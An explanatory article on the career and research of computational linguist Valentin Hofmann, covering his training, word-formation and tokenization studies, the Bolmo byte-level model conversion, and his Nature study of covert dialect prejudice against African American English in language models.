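# Valentin Hofmann: career and research from Oxford and LMU Munich to the Allen Institute for AI

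## Education, posts, collaborators and honours

Valentin Hofmann is a computational linguist who uses computer programs to study language and also draws on linguistics to study the programs themselves. He is Junior Professor for Information and Language Processing Using AI Methods at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU Munich) and a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a research centre that LMU shares with the Technical University of Munich. Most of his current research concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. His best-known paper, published in the journal *Nature* in 2024, showed that language models attach negative stereotypes to people who write in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, even when nobody mentions race.

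Hofmann held his junior professorship at LMU by April 2026, though neither LMU nor MCML gives a start date. This fixed-term German post is roughly equivalent to an assistant professorship, and its holder leads research independently. On 16 April, MCML (2026) welcomed him as a principal investigator and gave his LMU title. That month's newsletter from LMU's AI researchers, AI-HUB@LMU's *Latest Updates* (2026), also listed him as an LMU professor. LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Valentin Hofmann* places his post at the university's Center for Information and Language Processing (CIS). CIS is part of the languages faculty, and Hofmann had worked there as a student.

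### From Slavic studies to Seattle

Hofmann studied the humanities before moving into computing. His CV from about 2022 lists two bachelor's degrees at LMU, in linguistics and Slavic studies, both running from April 2013 to July 2017. He spent a semester of 2015 at the University of Zagreb and another at Lomonosov Moscow State University. His first research job, in 2013 and 2014, was as a student assistant at LMU's Institute of Historical Linguistics.

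In October 2017 he moved to Oxford for a one-year master's degree in linguistics (MSt), advised by Janet Pierrehumbert, which he finished with distinction in July 2018. In October 2018 he began a doctorate (DPhil) at Oxford and also enrolled at LMU for a second master's, in computational linguistics and computer science, under Hinrich Schütze. He completed the LMU degree in September 2020. From June 2019 he was also a research assistant at CIS. At Oxford he taught phonetics and phonology, and later helped teach a course on language technology for social scientists.

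Two stays elsewhere followed. From March to July 2022 Hofmann was a research intern in the language team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In September 2022 he joined the natural language processing group at Stanford as a visiting student, with the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky as host. (Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language.)

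Hofmann's doctoral thesis, dated Michaelmas (autumn) term 2023 at Oxford, consists of five papers published at conferences between 2020 and 2022, with an introduction and a conclusion. All five deal with derivational morphology, the making of new words from existing ones with prefixes and suffixes, as in *build*, *builder*, *buildable*. Hofmann had published more than that by then. His CV lists eleven papers, and those he left out of the thesis include studies of political language on the discussion site Reddit and of regional variation. His interest in what language reveals about its speakers therefore goes back at least to the preparation of the *Nature* paper, though little of it shows in the thesis topic.

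After Oxford, Hofmann became a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and at the University of Washington. On his homepage from about 2024, Hofmann lists his Ai2 title as Young Investigator and says he worked with Noah Smith and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, both professors at the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science. Smith and Hajishirzi also directed Ai2's programme to build language models in the open, according to the Allen School's *A way with words and trillions of tokens* (2024).

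Hofmann worked at Ai2 between his thesis and his return to Munich, but the exact dates are hard to establish. The Allen School referred to him as an Ai2 researcher in October 2024, and he was still taking on an intern there in July 2025.

Ai2 suited Hofmann's research because it offered access to training data, which companies mostly keep secret. Without that data, an outsider who finds odd behaviour in a model cannot check where it came from. Smith told the Allen School that the aim was to build a strong model whose data was also fully available for inspection.

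### The two supervisors

Pierrehumbert studies the sounds and structure of words and how both vary between speakers and between communities. In the thesis, *Computational Investigations of Derivational Morphology* (2023), Hofmann cites a study by Pierrehumbert and Jeremy Needle as evidence that the use of prefixes and suffixes varies with gender. Schütze takes a computational approach, starting with how a program can represent what a word means. Hofmann lists Schütze's WordSpace, from the early 1990s, among the first systems to do this by counting.

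Such systems count how often each word occurs near every other word in a large body of text. *Doctor* and *nurse* both occur near *hospital* and *patient*, so their rows of counts are similar, and the program treats words with similar rows as similar in meaning. It then compresses the rows mathematically. The drawback is that the full table is large, because it needs a cell for every pair of words in the vocabulary. From about 2013 researchers largely gave up counting and instead trained neural networks (programs made of many simple adjustable units) to predict a word's neighbours, and language models grew out of that change.

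Hofmann writes in his doctoral thesis acknowledgements that he moved to Oxford because of Pierrehumbert's view of language, and that she encouraged him to turn to computational linguistics. Schütze became his supervisor "almost by coincidence", and Hofmann credits him with transforming the way he worked as a researcher.

Hofmann argues in his thesis that new words had seemed less predictable than they are because earlier computer models mostly worked from a word's form, neglecting its meaning, and ignored who was speaking and in what setting. Schütze's field supplied tools for the first problem, and researchers in Pierrehumbert's had long studied the second. Both supervisors are named on ten of the eleven papers on the CV, and both have continued to work with him since the degree. Pierrehumbert is a co-author of a paper by Hofmann and others at the 2026 International Conference on Machine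 Learning, and Schütze is a co-author of a dataset of queer slang that the NeurIPS conference has chosen for a spotlight presentation in December 2026.

### Language models, tokens and human feedback

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next piece of text. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives *Paris* a high probability and *Tuesday* a very low one. To generate text, the program picks one of the likely pieces, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the piece after that. It produces an essay by repeating this step many times.

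Learning uses the same step. The program assigns its probabilities at some point in a real text, and the training procedure compares them with the piece that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which a large model has billions, so that the actual piece would have received a slightly higher probability. Regularities in the text that help prediction tend to end up in the model, without anyone entering rules of grammar or facts about France by hand. These can include regularities in how people write about one another. Some earlier models, such as Google's BERT, which Hofmann used in doctoral research, learn on the same principle by filling in a hidden word in the middle of a sentence.

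Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, a researcher can set up a sentence, look up the probabilities of particular words, and see how they shift when a single feature of the sentence changes. This method matters for much of Hofmann's research, and it lets a researcher study the model without asking it a question and taking the answer at face value.

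Tokenization splits text into pieces called tokens, most of which are words or fragments of words. In an example from LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the model behind ChatGPT receives "LMU München" as three tokens, "LM", "U" and "München". Each token has a number in a fixed list. The model works with these numbers and never directly processes the letters inside "München".

A byte-level model reads text as bytes, the basic units in which computers store it, instead of such chunks. In English, one byte is roughly one letter. "LMU München" is twelve bytes, because the space takes one and the *ü* takes two. The byte-level model therefore processes twelve steps, while the token-based model processed three. That difference is a large part of why developers have preferred tokens.

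A model trained only to continue text is an unreliable assistant, because it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore add human feedback training, which trains the model further on people's judgements of its answers. In the usual version, people see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second program learns from many such choices to predict how highly people would rate a new answer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Because the method can only act on what raters notice, it may leave in place an unwanted association that affects the model's output in ways no rater is looking for.

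### Who worked with Hofmann on what

Leonie Weissweiler, who completed a doctorate at CIS in 2024, has worked with Hofmann on grammar and word formation. MCML's *Research Group Valentin Hofmann* lists five of their joint papers from 2022 to 2024. The first is about finding case markers, the endings that show a noun's role in a sentence, without labelled examples. Two more test whether language models handle the English construction in "the better your syntax, the better your semantics". Weissweiler and Hofmann shared first authorship of a 2023 study of how well ChatGPT inflects made-up words in several languages. The latest paper, a November 2024 preprint with David Mortensen and both of Hofmann's supervisors, is about derivational morphology, which Hofmann's thesis also covers.

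Benjamin Minixhofer, who collaborates with Hofmann on tokenization, came to Ai2 as an intern in the summer of 2025 to work with him and Luca Soldaini. Minixhofer is the first author of the group's October 2026 paper in *Nature* on a way to convert existing language models into byte-level ones. Hofmann is last author, a position that customarily goes to the senior researcher in this field. The same month, he and five colleagues gave a tutorial on tokenization at EMNLP, one of the main conferences in NLP.

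Hofmann's work on language and its speakers has involved the most collaborators. Jurafsky, his host at Stanford, co-authored the 2024 *Nature* paper on dialect, along with Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Sharese King, a linguist at the University of Chicago. King studies African American English and brought expertise that the computational researchers lacked. Earlier, Hofmann had worked with Xiaowen Dong on the language of polarized political groups on Reddit. He worked with Goran Glavaš and Nikola Ljubešić on adapting language models to regional differences. For a 2026 study of how audio models treat speakers' accents, he was part of a larger team that included Smith and Yulia Tsvetkov, also of the Allen School.

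Paul Röttger has worked with Hofmann on testing language models. Hofmann already thanks Röttger in the thesis as one of the colleagues at Oxford and Munich. With five others, they wrote *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), a critique of political questionnaires for chatbots, and presented it at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Hofmann's later *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) is also about testing, and covers how to choose questions to suit the model.

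These divisions overlap. For example, Hofmann worked with Manuel Tonneau and others on a 2026 paper that is as much about tests for bias as about speakers. They examined whether different ways of signalling a user's background lead researchers to the same conclusions about bias.

### Scholarships and paper awards

Hofmann's early honours were scholarships and grants for study. The Maximilianeum Foundation, whose scholarship he says goes to the top five school-leavers in Bavaria, supported him from October 2012 to July 2019. The German Academic Scholarship Foundation, which he describes as taking the top 0.5 per cent of school-leavers in Germany, and the State of Bavaria's Max Weber Program also began supporting him in 2012. He received money from the Krupp Foundation and the European Union's Erasmus exchange programme at the time of his 2015 stays abroad, and three small student research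 grants from LMU in 2016 and 2017. Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council and the German Academic Scholarship Foundation funded his doctorate from October 2018.

Hofmann's research awards have gone to papers with many authors. *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a study of accents in audio models, won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP 2026, held in Budapest in October, as MCML reported. Hofmann is eighth of its eleven authors. Dolma won a Best Resource Paper award at the ACL meeting in 2024, according to the Allen School. It is an open collection of three trillion tokens of English text that Ai2 assembled for training its language models, and Hofmann is one of 36 authors. Both awards recognise the teams more than any one member's contribution, so the papers on which Hofmann is first or last author are a better guide to his own research direction.

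In spring 2026, Hofmann became a fellow of the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI), a German graduate school, a role that includes teaching and mentoring. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists him as a member in natural language processing on its page *Valentin Hofmann*.

### The Bavarian project on models without tokens

The largest project of the new post so far grew out of a state programme. On 23 April 2026 Bavaria's science ministry announced a joint effort to build foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt to their tasks. According to FAU (2026), the university in Erlangen and Nuremberg, the budget for high-performance computing is 54.5 million euros, and the effort involves 48 leading researchers at eleven Bavarian universities, with 28 further positions for early-career scientists. The models are to handle several kinds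 of data at once, with an emphasis on open source. Health and robotics are the first areas of application, according to the University of Technology Nuremberg's *Launch of the Bavarian AI Foundation Model Initiative* (2026).

Hofmann leads one project in this programme with Yuki Asano of the Nuremberg university. LMU Munich's job advertisement *PhD Student in AI Foundation Models* describes the project's subject as "tokenizer-free foundation models for text and vision". Asano contributes the vision expertise. He heads the Fundamental AI Lab in Nuremberg and previously led a University of Amsterdam laboratory that worked with the chip company Qualcomm, according to DLD's *Yuki Asano*. His group studies models that combine language with other kinds of data and learn without human labels.

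The project extends Hofmann's byte-level work from converting finished models to developing new ones, and from text to images. The 54.5 million euros are for the whole initiative, and LMU has not published the project's share. The advertisement was for one doctoral student on a three-year contract from October 2026, with affiliations in Munich and Nuremberg and access to the initiative's computers.

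## Word formation and how language models split words

Much of Hofmann's research starts from the difference between derivation and inflection. Derivation makes new words, whereas inflection produces only the grammatical forms of a single word, such as *builds* and *built*. In the thesis, Hofmann illustrates the difference with an invented English verb, *barp*. Most speakers will agree on *barps*, *barped* and *barping*, but they can be much less sure about *barper*. It may not exist, or it could mean a person who barps, like *writer*, or a tool for barping, like *computer*. And if some things are *barpable*, the matching noun could be *barpableness* or *barpability*.

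Hofmann's first claim is that derivation is more predictable than previously thought when a model includes meaning and social setting. This contradicts some linguists, who have held that unpredictability distinguishes derivation from inflection. His work on this claim led to a second, that language models perform worse when tokenization ignores how words are built.

### Predicting the missing affix

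*DagoBERT* (Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze, 2020) tested the first claim by giving BERT a sentence with a gap, such as "this jacket is ___", together with the base *wear*. BERT had to choose the affixes (prefixes or suffixes) that completed the word, here *un-* and *-able* for *unwearable*. The sentences came from Reddit, where people coin words freely. The researchers collected 413,271 different derived words in about 124 million sentences, but used only those that occurred fewer than 128 times in their experiments, such as *antihomework*, *alaskaness* and *unnicknameable*. BERT is unlikely to have memorized words that rare, so a correct answer suggests some knowledge of word formation.

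DagoBERT is BERT after further training on this task. It ranks the possible affixes and scores 1 if the right one comes first, a half if second, a third if third, and so on, with nothing below tenth place. On bases absent from the further training, DagoBERT averaged 0.40 for prefixes and 0.42 for suffixes. An older kind of neural network, adapted from the best previous system, scored 0.13 and 0.16, and random guessing scored about 0.07. When the same bases could appear in both training and test, DagoBERT reached 0.73 and 0.77, and the older network came much closer, with 0.62 and 0.70.

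A score of 0.40 is what a system would get if it always ranked the right affix between second and third. That supports "more predictable than thought" but falls well short of "predictable". The scoring was strict, though. It would have counted *superwearable* as an error, even though a jacket could be described that way, and many of DagoBERT's actual errors were near misses such as *-ness* for *-ity*. The experiment covers only the part of the claim about meaning, which BERT picks up from the sentence. A separate paper in the thesis considers social factors in predicting which families of related words will grow.

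The tokenizer caused problems throughout. For example, it splits *unallowed* into *una*, *llo* and *wed*, which leaves neither the prefix nor the base intact, so the researchers inserted a hyphen to force a split into *un* and *allowed*. They then measured the effect of the tokenizer's splits by having BERT distinguish real derived words from bases with a random prefix attached. With BERT's parameters left unchanged, accuracy was 67 per cent with the correct split and 59 per cent with the tokenizer's own.

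### The trouble with "superbizarre"

Tokenizers split words badly because they are designed to compress text. The usual method starts from single characters, finds the most common adjacent pair in a large collection of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, typically 30,000 to 50,000 tokens in the models of that period. Word structure affects the result only where it coincides with frequent strings of letters. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, builds its vocabulary in a similar way, then splits each new word from left to right, taking the longest matching token at each step.

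The longest token at the start of *superbizarre* is *superb*, which takes the *b* from *bizarre* and leaves letters that mean nothing. BERT's input therefore begins with a word of praise, although *superbizarre* is a criticism. *Overseasoned* is split in the same way, into *overseas* and *oned*.

Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, tested how much word splitting matters by training two versions of BERT with the same vocabulary. One used the standard splits, and the other, DelBERT, used words divided into stems and affixes. Each model was given a single derived word to classify. It had to label words from Amazon reviews as typical of good or bad reviews, words from scientific papers as physics or computer science, and words from Reddit as entertainment or serious discussion. The three datasets each contained between 85,000 and 240,000 words.

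DelBERT did better than standard BERT on all three datasets. Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.64 against 0.62 on the Amazon data, 0.72 against 0.70 on the scientific papers and 0.70 against 0.66 on Reddit. There was little room for larger gaps, because people asked to classify a sample of the words were themselves right only 71 to 78 per cent of the time. On the Reddit words, a model given only the correct stem, without the affixes, scored 0.68, which also beat standard BERT, even though standard BERT had the whole word but split it badly.

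DelBERT did better than standard BERT on rare and moderately rare words, but standard BERT matched or slightly beat it on words with more than 500 occurrences. Hofmann and the two supervisors explain this with an idea from psychology, that a word's meaning can either be stored whole or worked out from its parts. A common word like *mobilize* appeared so often in BERT's training text that the model stores its meaning, so the odd split into *mob*, *ili* and *ze* does little harm. For a word like *templatize*, which did not occur in the English Wikipedia text used to train BERT, the model has only the pieces to work from.

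### A repair from 2022

Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert (2022) introduced Few Longest Token Approximation (FLOTA) in *An Embarrassingly Simple Method to Mitigate Undesirable Properties of Pretrained Language Model Tokenizers*. The method keeps a model's existing vocabulary but changes how a program uses it to split words. The obvious remedy, a new vocabulary built around word structure, would have required training a new model.

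WordPiece splits *undesirable* into *und*, *es*, *ira* and *ble*. FLOTA first looks for the longest string anywhere in the word that is in the vocabulary, which here is *desirable*. It removes that string, finds *un* in what remains, and puts the pieces in their original order, giving *un* and *desirable*. The user sets a maximum number of pieces per word, and FLOTA discards any letters left over once it reaches that number.

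On about 11,000 English words that linguists had divided by hand, the match with the human division rose from 66 to 90 per cent for BERT's vocabulary, and by at least 20 points for those of GPT-2 and XLNet, two other models of the time. Better splits did not always improve results. When the models sorted scientific papers into 20 subfields by title, with little training data, GPT-2's score rose from 0.32 to 0.38 and BERT's from 0.47 to 0.49, but XLNet's fell from 0.45 to 0.43. The gains were larger and more consistent when the researchers deleted some of the spaces between words to imitate a common fault in real text.

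When FLOTA's maximum number of pieces is set low, it often discards suffixes, which are needed for grammatical tasks such as telling nouns from verbs. Hofmann and colleagues did not expect it to help with Arabic, because it looks for unbroken strings of letters and Arabic interleaves the parts of a word. It also cannot find a stem that is missing from the vocabulary. All three papers concern small models that far larger ones have since replaced. A larger model trained on more text has stored more words whole, so the effect of a bad split may well be smaller today.

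### By rule or by analogy

DagoBERT showed that a language model can learn word formation from text but left open how. Linguists have debated for decades how people do it. One view is that learners extract a rule, such as "add *-ness* to an adjective in *-ish* to make a noun", and no longer need the examples it came from. The other is that they store the examples and form new words by analogy with similar ones. Analogy would explain why English speakers often accept *splang* as the past tense of the invented verb *spling*, which resembles *sing* and *ring*.

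Regular patterns cannot show which view is right, because both views predict the same result. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore studied the choice between *-ity* and *-ness*, which is regular for some adjectives and variable for others. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either. The paper appeared in *PNAS* in May 2025, after a preprint of the same title (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024).

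The team invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, among them *tegornable*, *friquish*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*. They recorded which noun GPT-J, an older language model, gave the higher probability. Because GPT-J's training text is public, they could fit two much simpler programs, both developed to model human behaviour, to the same words it had learned from. One program derives rules and applies the most reliable one that fits, while the other stores every word and judges new ones by their similarity to those. Each came in two versions, one counting every word once and one counting every occurrence.

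The programs can give different answers, as they did for the invented adjective *pepulative*. The rule program predicted *pepulativity* because *-ity* usually follows *-tive*. The analogy program, when it counted every occurrence of a word, predicted *pepulativeness* because it gave great weight to the similar word *manipulativeness*, which occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for *manipulativity*. GPT-J also predicted *pepulativeness*.

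Both programs matched GPT-J equally well on *-able* and *-ish*, as expected. On *-ous*, the analogy program that counted occurrences agreed with GPT-J for 70 per cent of the adjectives, and the better of the two rule versions for 66 per cent. On *-ive*, they agreed with it for 69 and 66 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results for invented words therefore narrowly favour analogy, but even the best program failed to match about three in ten of GPT-J's choices on *-ous* and *-ive*.

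A second test, more important to the argument, examined whether GPT-J uses analogy for the variable endings but rules for the regular ones. If it did, the frequency of a regular noun such as *selfishness* should make no difference, since the model would build the noun afresh each time. Hofmann and colleagues compared nouns that occurred at most ten times in the training text with nouns that occurred more than a hundred times. GPT-J favoured the attested form over its rival more strongly for the frequent nouns, with every ending and every prompt wording. The researchers conclude that no part of this pattern works by rule.

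The frequency test does not rule out rules, because it used words from GPT-J's training data. A model could store those words and apply a rule to new ones, in which case frequency would affect only the stored words. The invented adjectives are evidence against this, but they do not distinguish rules from analogy for the regular endings. A different rule program might also have matched GPT-J more closely than the one tested. The evidence for analogy is good for the variable endings and weaker for the regular ones, and it comes from one area of English grammar and mainly from one model.

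A University of Oxford press release, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, called the way these models generalize "surprisingly human-like". The paper's comparison with people was more mixed. When 22 native speakers judged the same invented adjectives, GPT-J agreed with the majority on 63 per cent of the *-ive* words and 50 per cent of the *-ous* words, where chance would give 50. The larger GPT-4 did worse, with 44 and 40 per cent. The analogy program that counted each word once matched the human choices best, at 76 and 64 per cent. People seem to rely on how many different words follow a pattern, while the language models are influenced by how often a few of those words occur.

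People also recognize familiar parts inside rare words, so *precancellation* seems familiar to someone who has hardly ever seen it. The team found no such effect in GPT-J, which gave slightly lower probabilities to rare words with recognizable parts than to rare words without them.

### Converting a model from tokens to bytes

Hofmann's later work on tokenization turns to byte-level models, which do without a fixed list of tokens, a more radical change than finding better places to split words. A fixed list hides letters, produces misleading splits, and suits English better than most other languages. It can also distort the output when a prompt stops in the middle of a word, a problem that Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) address in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*.

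Byte-level models nevertheless remained what Ai2 calls a research curiosity. One reason was the length of their input, since a text has on average at least four times as many bytes as tokens. Engineers had largely dealt with that by using a small network to group the bytes into patches before the main network processes them. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) suspect that the larger obstacle was training such models from scratch. Developers of token-based models keep improving their data and methods, and a byte-level project has to repeat that work at great expense to keep up.

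Hofmann and his colleagues converted a finished model to work with bytes, a process they call byteifying. They released the first results as Bolmo in December 2025, ten months before the *Nature* paper, "Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes". Bolmo 7B is based on Olmo 3 7B, an open Ai2 model with about seven billion parameters. The conversion keeps Olmo's large main network and replaces the parts around it. A small network reads the bytes, and a second component groups them into patches by deciding where each one ends. The main network then processes the patches much as it used to process tokens, and another small network turns the result back into bytes.

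The main network needs patches that end where the tokenizer would cut the text. This is hard because the tokenizer's cuts also depend on what comes next. For example, the tokenizer may cut after *Wor* in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". Earlier byte-level models placed boundaries using only the preceding bytes. Bolmo's boundary component also receives the next byte when it reads a prompt, which is enough to reproduce more than 99 per cent of the tokenizer's decisions.

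Training then has two stages. In the first, the researchers freeze the main network and train only the new parts, using 9.8 billion tokens of text, until the whole model behaves as much like the original Olmo as possible. In the second, they train everything together on another 39.3 billion tokens so that the main network can learn to use the spelling information it now receives. They estimate that both stages together take under one per cent of the training such a model usually needs. The first stage is not essential, though skipping it gave somewhat worse results. Its main benefit is that researchers can try out designs quickly.

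The preprint compares Bolmo with Olmo 3 and with three byte-level models trained from scratch, EvaByte, TFree-Hat and BLT. Each score is an average over a group of tests, with a maximum of 100.

| | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B (original) | EvaByte 6.5B | TFree-Hat 7B | BLT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 75.1 | 56.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 49.3 |
| Computer code | 40.7 | 39.5 | 31.2 | 36.9 | 31.6 |
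| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 | 27.0 | 35.8 | 15.7 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 65.5 | 66.3 | 54.0 | 62.1 | 49.0 |
| Other questions, multiple choice | 75.8 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 56.6 |
| Questions with free answers | 70.9 | 72.4 | 41.4 | 71.3 | 68.4 |

Bolmo's lead over Olmo 3 in spelling is large, but working with bytes explains only part of it. Bolmo's training text included exercises written to teach character skills in the style of one of the tests, and the other byte-level models, which weren't trained on these exercises, scored below Olmo 3. To check this, Minixhofer and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on the same text, and Bolmo still scored higher. Bolmo's small gain in code comes from problems where a model gets 16 attempts. On the first attempt, it was generally a little worse than Olmo 3.

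Mathematics scores fell the most, by more than six points. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the extra training, which also lowered the scores of an unconverted Olmo. Bolmo is also somewhat slower, producing about 125 bytes a second compared with 150 for Olmo 3. Longer patches make it faster but gradually reduce its quality, and at about 6.6 bytes per patch it becomes faster than Olmo 3. The speed tests covered one request at a time, so they do not measure how Bolmo would perform when serving many users at once.

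Conversion also lets developers reuse work that others have done to adapt Olmo 3 for particular purposes. The researchers took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, calculated how its main network differed from that of the ordinary Olmo 3, and added the difference to Bolmo. Without any more training, Bolmo's score for following instructions rose from 31 to 67 per cent, level with the instruction-trained version of Olmo 3.

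The conversion only partly answers Hofmann's older question about word structure. Bolmo learns to end its patches where the old tokenizer split the text, so a bad split can remain as a bad patch, although the model can now use the letters. It also keeps Olmo's token list to help it read the bytes. In 2021 Hofmann had recommended a vocabulary informed by word structure, but in the Bolmo preprint he and his coauthors write that it is "not clear" whether faithfulness to linguistics should play a role in designing language models. The preprint's main tests do not repeat the experiments with words like *superbizarre*.

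Models trained on bytes from the start can avoid the tokenizer's influence altogether. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) describes one that learns its own units during training, grouping bytes into words and then into stretches of up to four words. HKUNLP's *EvaByte* reports that a model trained on 1.5 trillion bytes rivals open token-based models trained on five times as much text, which would make it more data-efficient than the table might suggest.

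The table is not enough to choose between the two approaches, because Bolmo builds on Olmo 3 and the figure of under one per cent excludes Olmo 3's training. Conversion clearly takes less additional training for anyone who already has a good token-based model. It is unknown whether it gives a better model for the same total effort, and Minixhofer and colleagues have not trained their own design from scratch. Hofmann's Bavarian project on tokenizer-free models could supply part of that comparison.

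## Dialect prejudice in language models

Before studying dialect prejudice, Hofmann studied how language differs between groups. With Pierrehumbert and Schütze, he assembled the Reddit Politosphere, a collection of comments from more than 600 political forums over twelve years. With Dong and both supervisors, he used numerical representations of words to find topics that such groups discuss to different extents or frame differently. In the project with Glavaš and Ljubešić, he trained language models to predict both a text's missing words and where it came from, which made them better at handling regional varieties. In that work, he treated variation as something a model should learn. In the *Nature* paper, he and his coauthors tested whether models that have learned it also produce different judgments of speakers based on their dialect.

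### Overt and covert prejudice

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for covert prejudice, which appears in response to a cue such as dialect when no group is named. Earlier tests had looked for overt prejudice toward named groups, for example by asking a model to describe a member of one. Some social scientists argue that American racism became more covert after the civil rights movement, as people stopped voicing negative beliefs about Black people but continued to hold them.

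Linguists already had a way to detect dialect prejudice in people, the matched guise technique, which dates from 1960. Listeners hear the same content in two languages or dialects, often from one person who speaks both, and rate the speakers' character. Since the content is the same, a difference in the ratings points to an attitude towards the language variety. In a 2022 experiment by Sharese King and colleagues, people who heard a Black speaker give an alibi judged the speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in African American English (AAE) than when it was in Standardized American English (SAE).

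### How matched guise probing works

Matched guise probing applies the same idea to a language model, with written text in place of recordings. It starts with a pair of sentences that have the same meaning. One pair in the paper begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in AAE and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in SAE. (*Be* in the first version is a regular feature of AAE grammar, which marks something that happens habitually.)

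The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and look up the probability the model gives to a particular next word, such as *lazy*. They divide the probability after the AAE version by the probability after the SAE version and take the logarithm. The result is positive if *lazy* is more probable after AAE, negative if it is more probable after SAE, and zero if dialect makes no difference. They then average over all *n* pairs:

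association with AAE = (1/*n*) × sum of log [P(word | AAE text) / P(word | SAE text)]

This example uses three pairs and invented probabilities for *lazy*. After the first pair, the probabilities are 0.004 for AAE and 0.002 for SAE, a ratio of 2 and a logarithm of 0.69. After the second, they are 0.003 and 0.002, which gives 0.41. In the third, the probability is lower after the AAE version, 0.004 against 0.005, which gives −0.22. The average is 0.29, so *lazy* is typically about a third more probable after the AAE version. All the probabilities are so small that a user chatting with this model might never see the word, but the comparison still detects the association. Taking the ratio also cancels out the word's overall frequency.

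Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 model versions: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used several wordings of each prompt, because small changes in wording can shift a model's probabilities. Their main data were 2,019 tweets in AAE with SAE translations. A second set of 2,000 tweets contained AAE and SAE texts that were not translations of each other. For these, they averaged the probabilities within each dialect before taking the ratio. The unpaired tweets are more realistic, because people writing in different dialects rarely say exactly the same thing. But they don't isolate dialect as the paired tweets do, so any difference may come partly from topic.

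### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The researchers took the trait words from the Princeton Trilogy, a set of surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which American students chose the five adjectives that best described an ethnic group, and from a 2012 repeat of those surveys. They could use only 37 of the 84 adjectives, because the method works only with words that every model's tokenizer represents as a single token.

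In 1933 the students' top five adjectives for African Americans were *lazy*, *ignorant*, *musical*, *religious* and *stupid*. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most associated with AAE were *dirty*, *stupid*, *rude*, *ignorant* and *lazy*. For GPT-4 they were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. When the prompts named Black people and contained no dialect, GPT-4's top five became *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant*. Overall, the covert associations agreed most with the 1933 survey and least with the 2012 survey, while the overt ones showed the opposite trend.

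The paper's most quoted claim, that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any recorded in people, rests on an uneven comparison. The surveys named the group, so they recorded what students were willing to say openly, whereas the models responded to dialect alone. A fairer comparison would be with people in a matched guise experiment that used the same tweets and adjectives. Comparing a model's own overt and covert associations does not have this problem.

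The next test replaced adjectives with 84 occupations. *Professor*, *psychologist* and *economist* were among those least associated with AAE, and *cook*, *soldier* and *guard* were among the most. Occupations more strongly associated with AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of the association accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in prestige. A longer preprint by the same four authors, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports that this relationship was weak and not statistically significant for GPT-3.5, which strongly associated AAE with jobs in music and entertainment.

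For the courtroom tests, one prompt described a person accused of a crime, quoted one of the tweets as the person's statement, and ended "He should be". The researchers compared the probabilities of *acquitted* and *convicted*, after correcting for how probable each was without the tweet. A second prompt said that the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between life and death. The table gives overall rates from the published paper and rates for some individual models from the preprint. T5 could not be used in the conviction test because its vocabulary lacks the two words.

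| | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death sentence, AAE | Death sentence, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-2, largest | 55.8% | 56.0% | 45.7% | 35.6% |
| RoBERTa, large | 63.3% | 44.2% | 42.1% | 31.3% |
| RoBERTa, base | 82.1% | 77.7% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| T5, base | – | – | 11.1% | 16.5% |

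As exceptions to the pattern, two of the smaller models gave more death sentences to writers of SAE, and the largest GPT-2 convicted both groups equally often. Topic also affected the death-sentence result. With paired tweets alone, the rates were 27.3 per cent for AAE and 24.3 per cent for SAE, so dialect by itself accounts for a gap of three points rather than five. For convictions, the gap was larger with the paired tweets, at 67.6 per cent for AAE against 59.1 per cent for SAE.

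A real court would consider more than one tweet, but Hofmann and colleagues left out other evidence on purpose because it would have made the effect of dialect harder to isolate. They also wrote that using AI for hiring and legal decisions is "inherently problematic". The experiment tests whether dialect alone can change a model's decision. It does not estimate how often dialect would do so if the model also had a case file or a CV, so the percentages are not forecasts for real trials.

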